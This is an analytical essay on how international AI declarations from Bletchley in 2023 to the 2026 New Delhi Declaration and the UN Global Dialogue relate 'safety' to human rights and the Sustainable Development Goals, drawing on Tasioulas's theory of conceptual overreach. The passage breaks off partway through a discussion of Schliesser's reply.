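# Human rights, development goals and the meaning of "safety" in international AI declarations

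## The terms and the declarations in dispute

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint political statements on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these texts promote AI that is "safe" or "trustworthy", and most also mention human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that United Nations members adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. People who work on AI disagree about what this combination means. Some think diplomats have stretched the word "safety" to cover matters that already had good names. Others think a system that treats people unjustly is not safe. A prior question is whether the drafters redefined safety at all or simply listed several separate goals together.

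At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On 3 November 2023, the day after the summit ended, John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, said in the university's *Expert comment* that the concept of safety was "stretched" in the declaration. He said it covered "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals as well as the avoidance of catastrophe and of threats to life and limb.

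Tasioulas followed the remark by hoping that governments had in effect conceded that the "existential risk" framing, with its focus on human extinction and comparable disasters, was "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading". Taken alone, the remark sounds like a complaint, and he does have a theory of what goes wrong when a concept absorbs demands foreign to it, which he calls conceptual overreach. He then offered two less flattering explanations. The framing may have been a publicity move to begin with, or an attempt to find a notion neutral enough for rival political factions to accept. He did not choose between them, but the choice matters. If "safety" is broad because diplomats needed a broad word, there is no theory of safety behind it to defend or attack.

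Tasioulas also thought the declaration's value might be "largely symbolic", since somebody still had to translate its values into working regulation. He wanted citizens to take a serious part in this.

On the same page Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, made almost the opposite criticism. In his view, the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. The two men differed partly because Tasioulas was describing the declaration, while Mittelstadt was describing the decision about the summit's purpose. The official record supports Mittelstadt's account of that decision. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain called the meeting to identify next steps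 for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

### Three senses of safety

The oldest of the three meanings of "safety" comes from engineering. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take it from safety science, the discipline behind the industrial standards for electronic control systems and cars. In this sense, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely eliminate risk, so somebody has to judge what level is acceptable, and the answer varies between industries.

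A factory robot that could crush a worker's hand is a simple example of a safety problem. The engineer asks how often the arm will move while someone is within reach, how bad the injury would be, and whether a fence or a sensor would reduce the risk enough. Whether the robot is safe therefore depends on its setting, including whether it is behind a fence.

In the catastrophic-risk sense, safety means preventing mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. The usual example is a model that helps someone build a pathogen. Ministers used a version of this sense at the second AI summit. In the statement reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised severe risks from models able to help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and from models able to evade human oversight.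 Unlike the robot case, the pathogen case need not involve a malfunction, since the model may have given correct answers to someone who intended harm.

In the broad sense, safety means freedom from all serious harms of AI, including discrimination and rights violations. For example, a welfare office might use a fraud-detection algorithm that leads officials to stop payments to honest claimants from one ethnic group more often than to those from others. Those claimants suffer a serious wrong, even though nobody is physically injured and humanity is not in danger. British officials were already using a fairly broad classification in 2023. Their discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, as Fearnley and Habli recount, sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with bias, fairness and labour market disruption listed as societal harms.

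Some people also count exclusion from the benefits of AI as a safety issue. Among the Oxford commentators, Xiaolan Fu, who studies technology and development, hoped that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would consider the circumstances of developing countries, so that AI would be safe and beneficial in poor countries as well as rich ones. By contrast, Heloise Stevance, an AI researcher, wanted the fruits of AI to be fairly shared as well as "safe to eat", which makes fair sharing a separate demand from safety.

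The engineering and catastrophic-risk senses of safety can be treated as one narrow meaning for some purposes, but Fearnley and Habli argue that existential risk, like systemic injustice, is a recent addition to the engineering concept. They class both as "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. Their argument is a problem for anyone who appeals to engineering tradition to exclude rights from safety but still wants to include loss of control. It is weaker for human extinction, which is plainly a harm to human health on the largest scale. It is stronger for other concerns classed as existential risks, such as the worry that people might survive but lose their power to shape their future.

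### Duties, targets and hazards

Human rights, the SDGs and fairness work quite differently, though diplomatic texts tend to mention them together as if they were the same kind of thing.

A human right is a claim a person holds against an identifiable party, usually a state. The UN General Assembly listed such rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Two treaties of 1966 (one on civil and political rights, the other on economic, social and cultural rights) then made most of these rights legally binding on the states that ratify. A woman who loses a welfare benefit because of her ethnicity can therefore name the party that wronged her, cite the rule it broke and demand a remedy.

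A human rights treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States has never ratified the treaty on economic and social rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. States may realise economic and social rights gradually, as their means allow, but they may not discriminate in doing so. Companies build most AI systems, but they are not parties to these treaties. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, they have a responsibility to respect rights, which is weaker than a treaty duty.

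The SDGs are 17 policy goals, divided into 169 more specific targets. Under one of these targets, governments are to extend social protection to a substantial share of the poor and vulnerable by 2030. Statisticians track progress by the share of the population covered, and governments report on it voluntarily. A government that misses the target has not thereby wronged any particular person who could demand redress under the goals, even if that person has a claim under a human rights treaty.

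Fairness in automated decisions is harder to place, because it is partly a matter of statistics. In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), states encouraged one another to reduce bias in datasets, to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and to offer human review or redress. That leaves open what counts as biased. Take an invented case with two groups of 1,000 welfare claimants. In group A, 100 people have received too much money, and in group B, 50 have. The algorithm finds 80% of the overpaid people in each group, and in each group half of its accusations are correct:

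| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 100 | 50 |
| Correct accusations | 80 | 40 |
| False accusations | 80 | 40 |
| Honest claimants | 900 | 950 |
| Share of honest claimants falsely accused | 8.9% | 4.2% |

The algorithm is fair by one reasonable standard, because an accusation is equally reliable in both groups, but unfair by another, because an honest person in group A is about twice as likely to be falsely accused as one in the other group. Better programming will not remove this conflict as long as the groups differ in their rate of overpayment and the algorithm makes mistakes, so someone has to decide which standard matters.

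A safety engineer, a lawyer and a development official would interpret the same figures differently. The engineer sees a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, because the algorithm falsely accuses 120 people out of 2,000, and has to find out whether that rate is acceptable and how to lower it. The lawyer sees a possible breach of duty. Each of the 120 may have a claim to reasons and redress, and the members of group A can ask why they are twice as exposed to false accusation, even if the overall error rate is low. The development official measures progress towards a target. Regardless of what happened to the 120, if the office recovers enough money to bring another 500 poor people into the scheme, coverage rises and the country moves closer to its goal.

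When a speaker calls something a safety problem, it matters whether they mean a duty, a target or a hazard. If officials manage a duty as a hazard, they can come to accept a certain rate of failure. Describing a target as a hazard makes slow progress sound like harm that someone caused.

### What a declaration can and cannot do

In this debate, a declaration is a text that states endorse politically but that does not bind them in law. Governments evidently still think its wording is worth arguing over. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the statements for the 2025 Paris summit would take the form of a "non-binding instrument", yet the Council formally authorised the European Commission to negotiate them. National delegations then went over drafts at three meetings in January 2025 and sent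 in written comments, and the Commission submitted a revised text.

They cannot use it to create an enforceable right, fine a company or compel a laboratory to hand over a model for testing. Carissa Véliz, another of the Oxford commentators, warned that the summit would have failed if it produced only "a toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photos.

Still, a declaration can lead to further action. At Bletchley the governments resolved to meet again in 2024. They met in Seoul, where leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks) and a network to connect them. Over a longer period, a political text can even lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not a treaty either, but the two binding covenants followed 18 years later.

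A declaration also cannot cancel a duty that a state already has. In Seoul, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing international law, including human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". If a later summit text omits human rights, the welfare claimant's legal position does not change, although she and her lawyers have one less statement to cite. The SDGs lack this legal backing because they rest on a General Assembly resolution, which is itself a political commitment. People who want the SDGs taken seriously in AI policy therefore depend far more on summit declarations than people relying on human rights law do.

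### The texts in order of date

- **1 November 2023, Bletchley Declaration.** The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, with both China and the United States among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024.
- **21 March 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 78/265.** The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. It concerns only AI outside the military domain.
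- **21 and 22 May 2024, Seoul.** Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration on the first day. On the second, 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer ministerial statement. China signed neither.
- **10 and 11 February 2025, Paris.** India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not.
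- **19 February 2026, New Delhi Declaration.** India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsements: 90 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and China among them), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.
- **6 and 7 July 2026, UN dialogue in Geneva.** Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which the General Assembly had set up by consensus in August 2025.

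The figures in this list do not all measure support. Countries that signed in Paris endorsed a specific text. In March 2024, a state only had to refrain from calling for a vote to be counted. The Geneva meeting was even less like a signing. Its outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and sending a delegation did not commit a government to anything in it.

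## How each declaration connects safety, human rights and development

Diplomats can put safety, human rights and the SDGs into one sentence without changing the meaning of any of them. They commonly join these terms in four ways, only two of which affect what "safe" means.

### Four relations between the words

Take the welfare office's fraud-detection algorithm again, and suppose that it discriminates but injures nobody. Governments could write any of these:

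- A safe system is one that respects human rights. Rights are then part of the definition, and the algorithm is unsafe simply because it discriminates.
- Safety measures must prevent discrimination and other harms. Safety still means freedom from unacceptable harm, but the list of harms is longer, and an official may still ask how much discrimination is tolerable.
- AI should be safe, fair and respectful of human rights. This is a list, and the algorithm can be perfectly safe while failing on the other two counts.
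- Safe AI will help people enjoy their rights and help countries reach the SDGs. Rights and goals are then benefits that safe AI should serve. An algorithm that does nothing for the poor could still be safe.

A text uses the broad sense of safety if it defines safety through rights or counts rights violations among the harms that safety measures must prevent. A list that names safety and fairness separately suggests the narrow sense, since there is little reason to name fairness if "safe" already covers it. This is weak evidence, because diplomats add items to lists when a delegation asks for them, and the items often overlap.

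The benefit relation can weaken the case for safety rules. If the purpose of making AI safe is to help poor countries develop, a safety rule that slows their development starts to look like a mistake. The General Assembly came close to that position in 2024.

### Bletchley, paragraph by paragraph

The first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration lends support to Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration stretched safety to cover almost every value. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories affirm that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". This could mean that being human-centric and responsible is part of being safe, or that it is a further requirement. The fifth paragraph refers to "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", which makes safety one more property on the list. In the rest of the opening paragraph,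 the signatories welcome international efforts to promote sustainable development and protect human rights, which are aims of cooperation on AI in general.

The declaration mentions the Sustainable Development Goals only once, in its second paragraph. There the signatories affirmed both the need for the safe development of AI and the need to use its opportunities "for good and for all". The goals fall under the second need, along with health, education, food security, clean energy, biodiversity and "the enjoyment of human rights". The paragraph presents human rights as something AI might help people achieve, rather than something it might take away.

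The third paragraph turns to risks, starting with those in the "domains of daily life" that the signatories had just named, such as housing, employment and justice. The welfare claimant would look here for her own case and find a list of ten matters to address, with the protection of human rights first, fairness third, safety sixth and bias mitigation ninth. Listing these separately suggests that the drafters did not think safety included fairness and human rights. But the list also includes "ethics" and "regulation", and fairness and bias mitigation are nearly the same thing, so it can't be treated as a careful classification.

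The fourth paragraph begins, "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The signatories had in mind deliberate misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. Tasioulas's best textual argument rests on the word "particular". If frontier models pose *particular* safety risks, the risks in the previous paragraph were presumably safety risks too, though more ordinary ones. Safety would then include preventing bias and rights violations. This reading is possible but strained, because safety was itself only one of the ten matters listed in that earlier paragraph.

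The remaining paragraphs are mostly about frontier AI. Countries resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on its risks. Developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation, above all to prevent misuse and loss of control. The closing agenda, which the signatories framed as addressing "frontier AI risk", has two items, a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and national policies to deal with them. Development comes up once more, in the sixth paragraph, which begins with everyone's role in keeping AI safe and then turns to the digital divide and the needs of developing countries without explaining the connection.

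Tasioulas's charge fails if read literally, because no sentence in the declaration clearly makes human rights part of safety, and none comes close to doing so for the SDGs. The charge is more plausible when applied to the document as a whole. Britain's summary of the summit called the document a declaration "on AI safety", and a reader who takes that label seriously will naturally assume that everything in it, including clean energy and biodiversity, is a safety matter.

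Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint on the same web page, the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, saying that the summit had kept to existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. This does not match the declaration's wording exactly either, because the declaration mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but contains neither "existential" nor "terrorism". But he was right that the commitments focus on frontier risks. The signatories called everyday risks urgent and frontier risks "especially urgent", then wrote an agenda only for frontier risks. For everyday harms, they welcomed work that others were doing elsewhere. Mittelstadt feared that governments would use frontier AI as an excuse not to regulate harms that researchers already understood, and nothing in the declaration would prevent that.

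On the same page, Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, praised the summit and used "safety" in the broad sense. His "security and safety challenges" ranged from disinformation and bias in public services to cyber-attacks and easier access to biochemical weapons. Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, thought the summit still concentrated on long-term risks and had never put social justice at the centre. At least two people in the debate therefore thought the agenda was narrow, while Tasioulas thought it had been stretched.

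### The General Assembly's definition

Four and a half months after Tasioulas made his remark, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which fits it much better. The preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", "for the purpose of this resolution", as non-military systems with nine qualities throughout their life cycle, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. They must be reliable, explainable, ethical, responsible, inclusive, centred on people and privacy-preserving. The two disputed qualities are that they must be "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights and international law" and "sustainable development oriented".

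This definition includes both human rights and development, and it is demanding. Engineers ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but *full* respect for human rights allows no acceptable level of remaining risk. The systems must also promote rights. A spam filter that works very well and violates nobody's rights might still have trouble meeting the definition, because it is hard to say how it is oriented to sustainable development.

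The Assembly not only stretched the meaning of "safety" but also left its narrow meanings out of the definition. None of the nine qualities is freedom from injury, resistance to attack or people's ability to keep control of a system. "Reliable" comes nearest to the engineering sense of safety, but a system can be reliable and still do harm.

The definition is limited evidence for a broad meaning of "safe", because the Assembly defined the whole phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" without saying which qualities belong to which adjective. Someone who prefers the narrow meaning could argue that respect for rights and concern for development explain "trustworthy", leaving "safe" with its ordinary meaning. The text does not rule this out, but it would mean that the Assembly defined safe and secure systems while saying almost nothing about what "safe" and "secure" mean. The definition also appears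 in the preamble, which explains why the Assembly is acting, and it applies only to this resolution.

The Assembly's definition requires these systems to be oriented to sustainable development and to protect human rights. In the same sentence, the Assembly then recognised that they can speed up progress towards all 17 SDGs and help to protect human rights. That claim is true partly by definition, so it doesn't show whether AI in general will help with either.

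The next paragraph of the preamble treats the same concerns as harms. Without adequate safeguards, the Assembly wrote, AI could widen digital divides, reinforce biases, lead to discrimination, undercut human rights and "hinder progress" towards the SDGs. In the terms of the previous section, the resolution counts missing a target as a hazard. Accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", the main concerns of the narrow senses of safety, come last in the paragraph. The resolution does not mention loss of control or biological weapons.

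Human rights have their own paragraph in the operative part, where the Assembly makes decisions and requests. In paragraph 5, it asks states to stop using any AI system that cannot comply with international human rights law, or whose risks to people's rights are "undue". The first condition sets a duty with no threshold, while the second is closer to an engineer's test because somebody has to decide which risks are undue. Neither condition depends on the word "safe", so the welfare claimant's lawyer could rely on paragraph 5 without taking a view on what safety means.

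*Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security essay by human rights advocates, quotes the resolution as also calling on states to "prevent harm to individuals caused by artificial intelligence systems", but paragraph 5 has no such clause. The clause would tie rights to the prevention of harm much more closely than the states agreed to do.

Development gets stronger treatment than rights in one respect. In paragraph 2 the Assembly stressed that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI must "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access". A government that wanted strict testing before release, for instance, would have to show that the testing did not keep useful systems from poor countries. A supporter of development could answer that a standard only rich countries can meet protects nobody in poor ones, and the Assembly clearly had poor countries in mind. Even so,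 the benefit relation here limits safety measures that would reduce access.

### Seoul

The leaders who met in Seoul two months later welcomed the resolution and credited it with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". They also used its phrase, calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but did not adopt its definition.

The leaders' declaration instead describes "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity" as "interrelated goals", in the copy that the Australian Government published with the summit's other texts. Safety is therefore one goal in a list, and inclusivity covers most of what the Assembly had put into its definition. The leaders wanted cooperation on all three goals to bring benefits, including protecting human rights and supporting uses of AI that advance the SDGs.

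An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, deals with the science of AI safety and does not mention human rights. Governments planned to share information on models' capabilities and risks, exchange datasets for testing, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". In the last phrase, "safety incidents" may mean something more specific than "harms", or it may be redundant.

The ministers met the next day and arranged their statement under three headings, one for each goal. Under "Safety", they undertook to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" from both current and frontier systems. They also wrote that the principles for AI safety and security include "privacy and accountability". Privacy is a human right, protected by the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights, so the ministers made one human right part of what safety requires, as the Assembly had done for all of them. They also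 asked developers to prevent and remedy "adverse impacts", a phrase broad enough to cover the welfare algorithm, although none of the three Seoul texts uses the words "bias" or "discrimination".

Most of the rest of the safety chapter is about severe risks from frontier models. The ministers recognised that they had a role in promoting outside evaluation of these models and in finding thresholds at which the risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit. The chapter cites human rights law, along with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, as law that governments should obey when they deal with severe risks, but its list of things that a dangerous model threatens does not include human rights.

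The SDGs appear under "Inclusivity", where ministers hoped to draw developing countries into joint efforts towards them. The ministers also thought that AI could help to protect human rights and, in the same paragraph, that it could help in "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents". This is roughly the engineering sense of safety, but it concerns AI keeping people safe rather than the safety of AI itself. Under "Innovation", the ministers wanted to ease the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety", which treats the two as separate. Within a few pages, they treated a right as part of safety, as something alongside safety and as something that AI could promote, so it seems unlikely that anybody was working from a theory of how these ideas relate.

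### Paris and New Delhi

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement of the Paris summit, which France and India chaired in February 2025. Its signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". All six terms have a counterpart in the Assembly's wording of the previous year, but the Assembly used "human-centric", "ethical" and respect for rights to explain what a safe, secure and trustworthy system was. The Paris statement lists all six side by side. The signatories also called for reflection on "questions of safety, sustainable development, innovation", international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. In this list, the clearest in any of the texts, safety is one of about nine topics rather than the name for all of them.

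In the opening paragraph, the signatories wrote that they had launched actions to bridge digital divides "through accelerating progress towards" the SDGs. They did not say that safe AI would serve this purpose. They did write that enjoying the benefits of AI depends on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they praised Bletchley and Seoul for progress in international cooperation on AI safety. They then promised to continue work on information integrity and transparency. Online platforms also use "trust and safety" as the name for the teams that remove abusive content, and the promise fits that meaning at least as well as Bletchley's. The statement does not refer to frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

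The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft from three days before the summit, already had the same wording on safety, rights and the SDGs. It also had a footnote, missing from Canada's copy, that limited the statement to civil uses of AI. That limit seems inconsistent with the reference to humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The drafters may have had a reason, but a simpler explanation is that they compiled the list without checking each item against the statement's scope.

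The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 departs from the earlier declarations. Its full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk", "human rights" or "Sustainable Development Goals". In the chapter closest to the topic of safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security, technical solutions, policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", whereas governments at Bletchley had found it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of frontier AI.

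The declaration does not mention the SDGs, but most of it is about development: affordable access to computing, open-source applications, skills, connectivity, science and "shared developmental aspirations". The participants did not present any of this as part of safety, or as something that safety serves. They dropped the word "safety" and changed the subject to development, so the declaration is not evidence that the word's meaning has expanded to include development.

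The omissions predate any last-minute bargaining in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft from 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text, and it already lacked all of the omitted words. They may have been cut from an earlier version, or no draft may ever have included them.

Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, called the New Delhi text a missed opportunity for human rights. She is right that the participants described AI as advancing "social good" without attaching any rights standard to the phrase. By contrast, she wrote that governments in Paris had "anchored" AI governance in human rights, which seems generous. The Paris signatories did mention human rights, unlike the New Delhi participants, but only in two sentences, both of them lists.

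### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

At the United Nations, governments retained both the SDGs and human rights but did not link either to safety. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Each year they are to summarise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Their mandate does not use the word "safety" or specify which risks count as safety risks, so they can study both pathogens and welfare algorithms without deciding what the two have in common.

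The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its overall purpose is to enable AI to contribute to the SDGs and to close digital divides. Under that purpose the Assembly listed seven subjects for discussion, including the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (item a), capacity gaps (item b) and respect for human rights (item e).

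The Assembly used the 2024 phrase again 17 months later, but human rights were now outside it. Item (e) would have been largely redundant if the Assembly had still been using its earlier definition. It had adopted that definition only for the purpose of resolution 78/265 and did not repeat it in 2025, although one could argue that recalling the resolution in the preamble brought the definition along. The SDGs, by contrast, went from being both part of the definition and a benefit of safe AI in 2024 to being the declared aim of the whole discussion in 2025, with safety as one subject under it.

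People who sent written submissions to the Dialogue before its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, also treated safety and development as separate matters. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported how different groups ranked the themes. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These rankings would make little sense if access to AI were simply part of AI safety. They do not show what respondents meant by "safety", however, and a civil society group that ranked it first may well have been thinking of discrimination.

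Some speakers used "safety" in the broad sense. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted any future agreement to put safety first, particularly the safety of children from manipulation and abuse. According to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), he said that medicines must be proven safe before they reach a child and toys must pass tests, yet AI had reached children's friendships and "most private questions" before anyone had asked what it would do to them. Guterres was extending ordinary product safety to harms that toy tests don't cover. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, went further towards a rights-based definition, arguing that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Genocide Convention should guide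 safeguards.

Governments did not negotiate or adopt these remarks. The meeting's only formal product was a co-chairs' summary, which was all the Assembly had asked of the first Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. The Assembly left the attempt to "agree on common understandings" to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. They will consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance, which gives states another chance to decide whether item (e) belongs inside item (a).

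The broad sense of safety may enter agreed texts most easily through the protection of children. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments that governments made at a French-led summit the same summer, covering "safety-by-design", chatbots suited to the age of their users and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sexual abuse violates a child's rights and harms the child's health, so the same measures fit both the engineering and broad senses of safety, and governments can agree on them without first settling the definition.

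Rights can also limit safety measures, which none of the four relations covers. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted by UN members in 2024, governments undertook to protect freedom of expression and access to information when they mitigate potential harms, as Anzabi notes. For example, if a state ordered chatbots to refuse all questions about an epidemic in order to stop false rumours, it would be acting against a harm, but the Compact would still be a reason against the order. If the definition of safety includes all human rights, this is a case of one kind of safety limiting another. The conflict is easier to describe if rights and safety are separate.

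### The texts compared

The table covers only the texts that governments adopted or endorsed, so it leaves out the Geneva summary. "Rights" means human rights in general unless a cell names a particular right. Only the Bletchley Declaration and resolution 78/265 mention bias, which is what the welfare claimant complained about.

| Text | Part of the definition of safe AI | Harm that safety must prevent | Listed beside safety | Benefit that AI should serve |
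|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Doubtful: rights and bias are matters to address, but only frontier risks are expressly "safety risks" | Rights, fairness, bias mitigation | Rights and SDGs |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Yes, rights and sustainable development, but for the whole phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Yes: discrimination, rights violations and slower progress on the SDGs, as risks of AI without safeguards | No | Rights and SDGs |
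| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No | Unspecified "broad range of risks" | Innovation and inclusivity | Rights and SDGs |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Privacy and accountability only | Unspecified "adverse impacts" | Inclusivity; "rights and safety" once | Rights and SDGs, under inclusivity |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Rights and sustainable development | SDGs, as an aim of the summit's actions and not of safety |
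| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No | No | Rights and capacity gaps | SDGs, as the purpose of the Dialogue |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Safety not mentioned | Safety not mentioned | Safety not mentioned | Development, without the SDGs |

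## The case for a narrow meaning of safety

The case for a narrow meaning of safety rests on what people lose if the word comes to cover every serious concern about AI, whoever widens it. Diplomats mostly did not redefine safety at Bletchley, but the case does not depend on whether they did. Tasioulas had published the theory behind his remark two years before the summit, and he had been making a similar argument about human rights for even longer.

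### What a concept loses when it grows

Tasioulas (2021), in *The inflation of concepts*, warns that conceptual overreach, in which a concept absorbs demands foreign to it, can lead people to treat that concept as a complete political ideology. He accepts very general words such as "ethics", "justice" and "morality", which have long covered wide areas of value and which we will always need. He objects when people raise a more specific concept to the same level, because it then becomes another word for everything good and people no longer have a word for the particular thing it used to mean.

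One of Tasioulas's examples is health, which the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) defines as "a state of complete physical, mental and social wellbeing". He thinks this contradicts common sense, since health is only one part of a good life, along with friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Someone who loses a week's sleep to sit with a dying friend gives up a little health for friendship. The WHO definition makes this trade-off hard to describe, because abandoning her friend would also have damaged her "health". The word "wellbeing" also already existed for what the WHO was defining.

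The main reason to define safety narrowly is that people can't weigh two values against each other unless they can tell them apart. Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Publication would help universities in poor countries, which can't afford access, but it might also help someone build a pathogen. If safety includes freedom from exclusion, then both publishing the model and withholding it are "the safe option". The minister will need separate terms for preventing harm and preventing exclusion before she can compare them, and using those terms will restore the distinction that the broad definition removed.

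Tasioulas also thinks a broad meaning of "safety" makes political agreement harder. People who disagree about most things can often make a deal on something limited, but less easily if each side's key concept contains its whole outlook. A politician who opposes every diversity policy might still want companies to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. She can support "AI safety" more easily if the phrase does not commit her to anything else.

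The WHO example is weaker than it seems, however. An overly broad definition does harm only if people use it to make decisions. The WHO has had this definition in its constitution since 1948 and still led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, presumably because the people running the campaign did not need the definition to decide what to do next.

Tasioulas's second worry is that a growing concept can distort the ideas it absorbs. If people classify mercy as a human right, for example, they will think that a convicted offender is entitled to it, and then it is no longer mercy. Human rights could be distorted in the same way if they are absorbed into the concept of safety. In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, Tasioulas argues that a right is more than an important interest because it comes with obligations. An obligation binds people whatever they want. It strongly resists trade-offs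 with other considerations, although an emergency may occasionally override it. Someone who breaks an obligation without an excuse does wrong, and if the obligation comes with a right, they wrong a particular person, who has grounds for resentment.

He does not think every universal interest can produce an obligation, because obligations are so demanding. It must be possible to comply with the obligation, the burden on others must not be excessive, and the obligation must be generally consistent with other rights.

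Engineers, by contrast, trade risk against cost. If officials treat the welfare claimant's case that way, her right no longer serves its purpose. So a human rights lawyer could make the strongest argument for keeping human rights out of "safety", which is that doing so protects those rights.

Some people want a narrow meaning of "safety" so that governments will concentrate on human extinction. Tasioulas also wants a narrow meaning, but he dislikes that focus. He wants several concepts, each with a different purpose, and his theory gives no reason to tie the word "safety" to extinction in particular.

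He had also objected to mixing human rights with development before AI was part of the discussion. In April 2015, five months before the United Nations adopted the SDGs, Tasioulas (2015) called the draft goals part of a "disturbing trend away from human rights" in *Global Health & Human Rights*. He does accept some new uses of rights language. In *Are human rights taking over the space once occupied by politics?*, Tasioulas (2019) counted debates about extreme poverty and LGBTQ rights among the genuine drivers of moral progress, but warned that people who present every political demand as a right blur the line between rights and "laudable aspirations".

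He puts his comment on the Bletchley Declaration more sharply in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), where he calls the signatories' aims a "highly unstructured list of concerns". He objects more to the lack of order than to the number of items. An article in The Conversation raised the same problem of how anyone was to interpret and prioritise the values in the declaration.

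A narrow definition of safety would make conflicts between safety and other goals visible, but it would not settle which goal should prevail. The Paris signatories listed safety, sustainable development and human rights as separate topics, much as Tasioulas would want, and did not indicate which should take priority in a conflict.

### Schliesser's reply

Several months before the summit, the philosopher Eric Schliesser attacked the whole theory in *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* (2023). He compares it to the story of the Fall, with concepts that start out pure until strategic people corrupt them. In Schliesser's view, Tasioulas himself chooses the pure starting point each time, to suit his own purposes.

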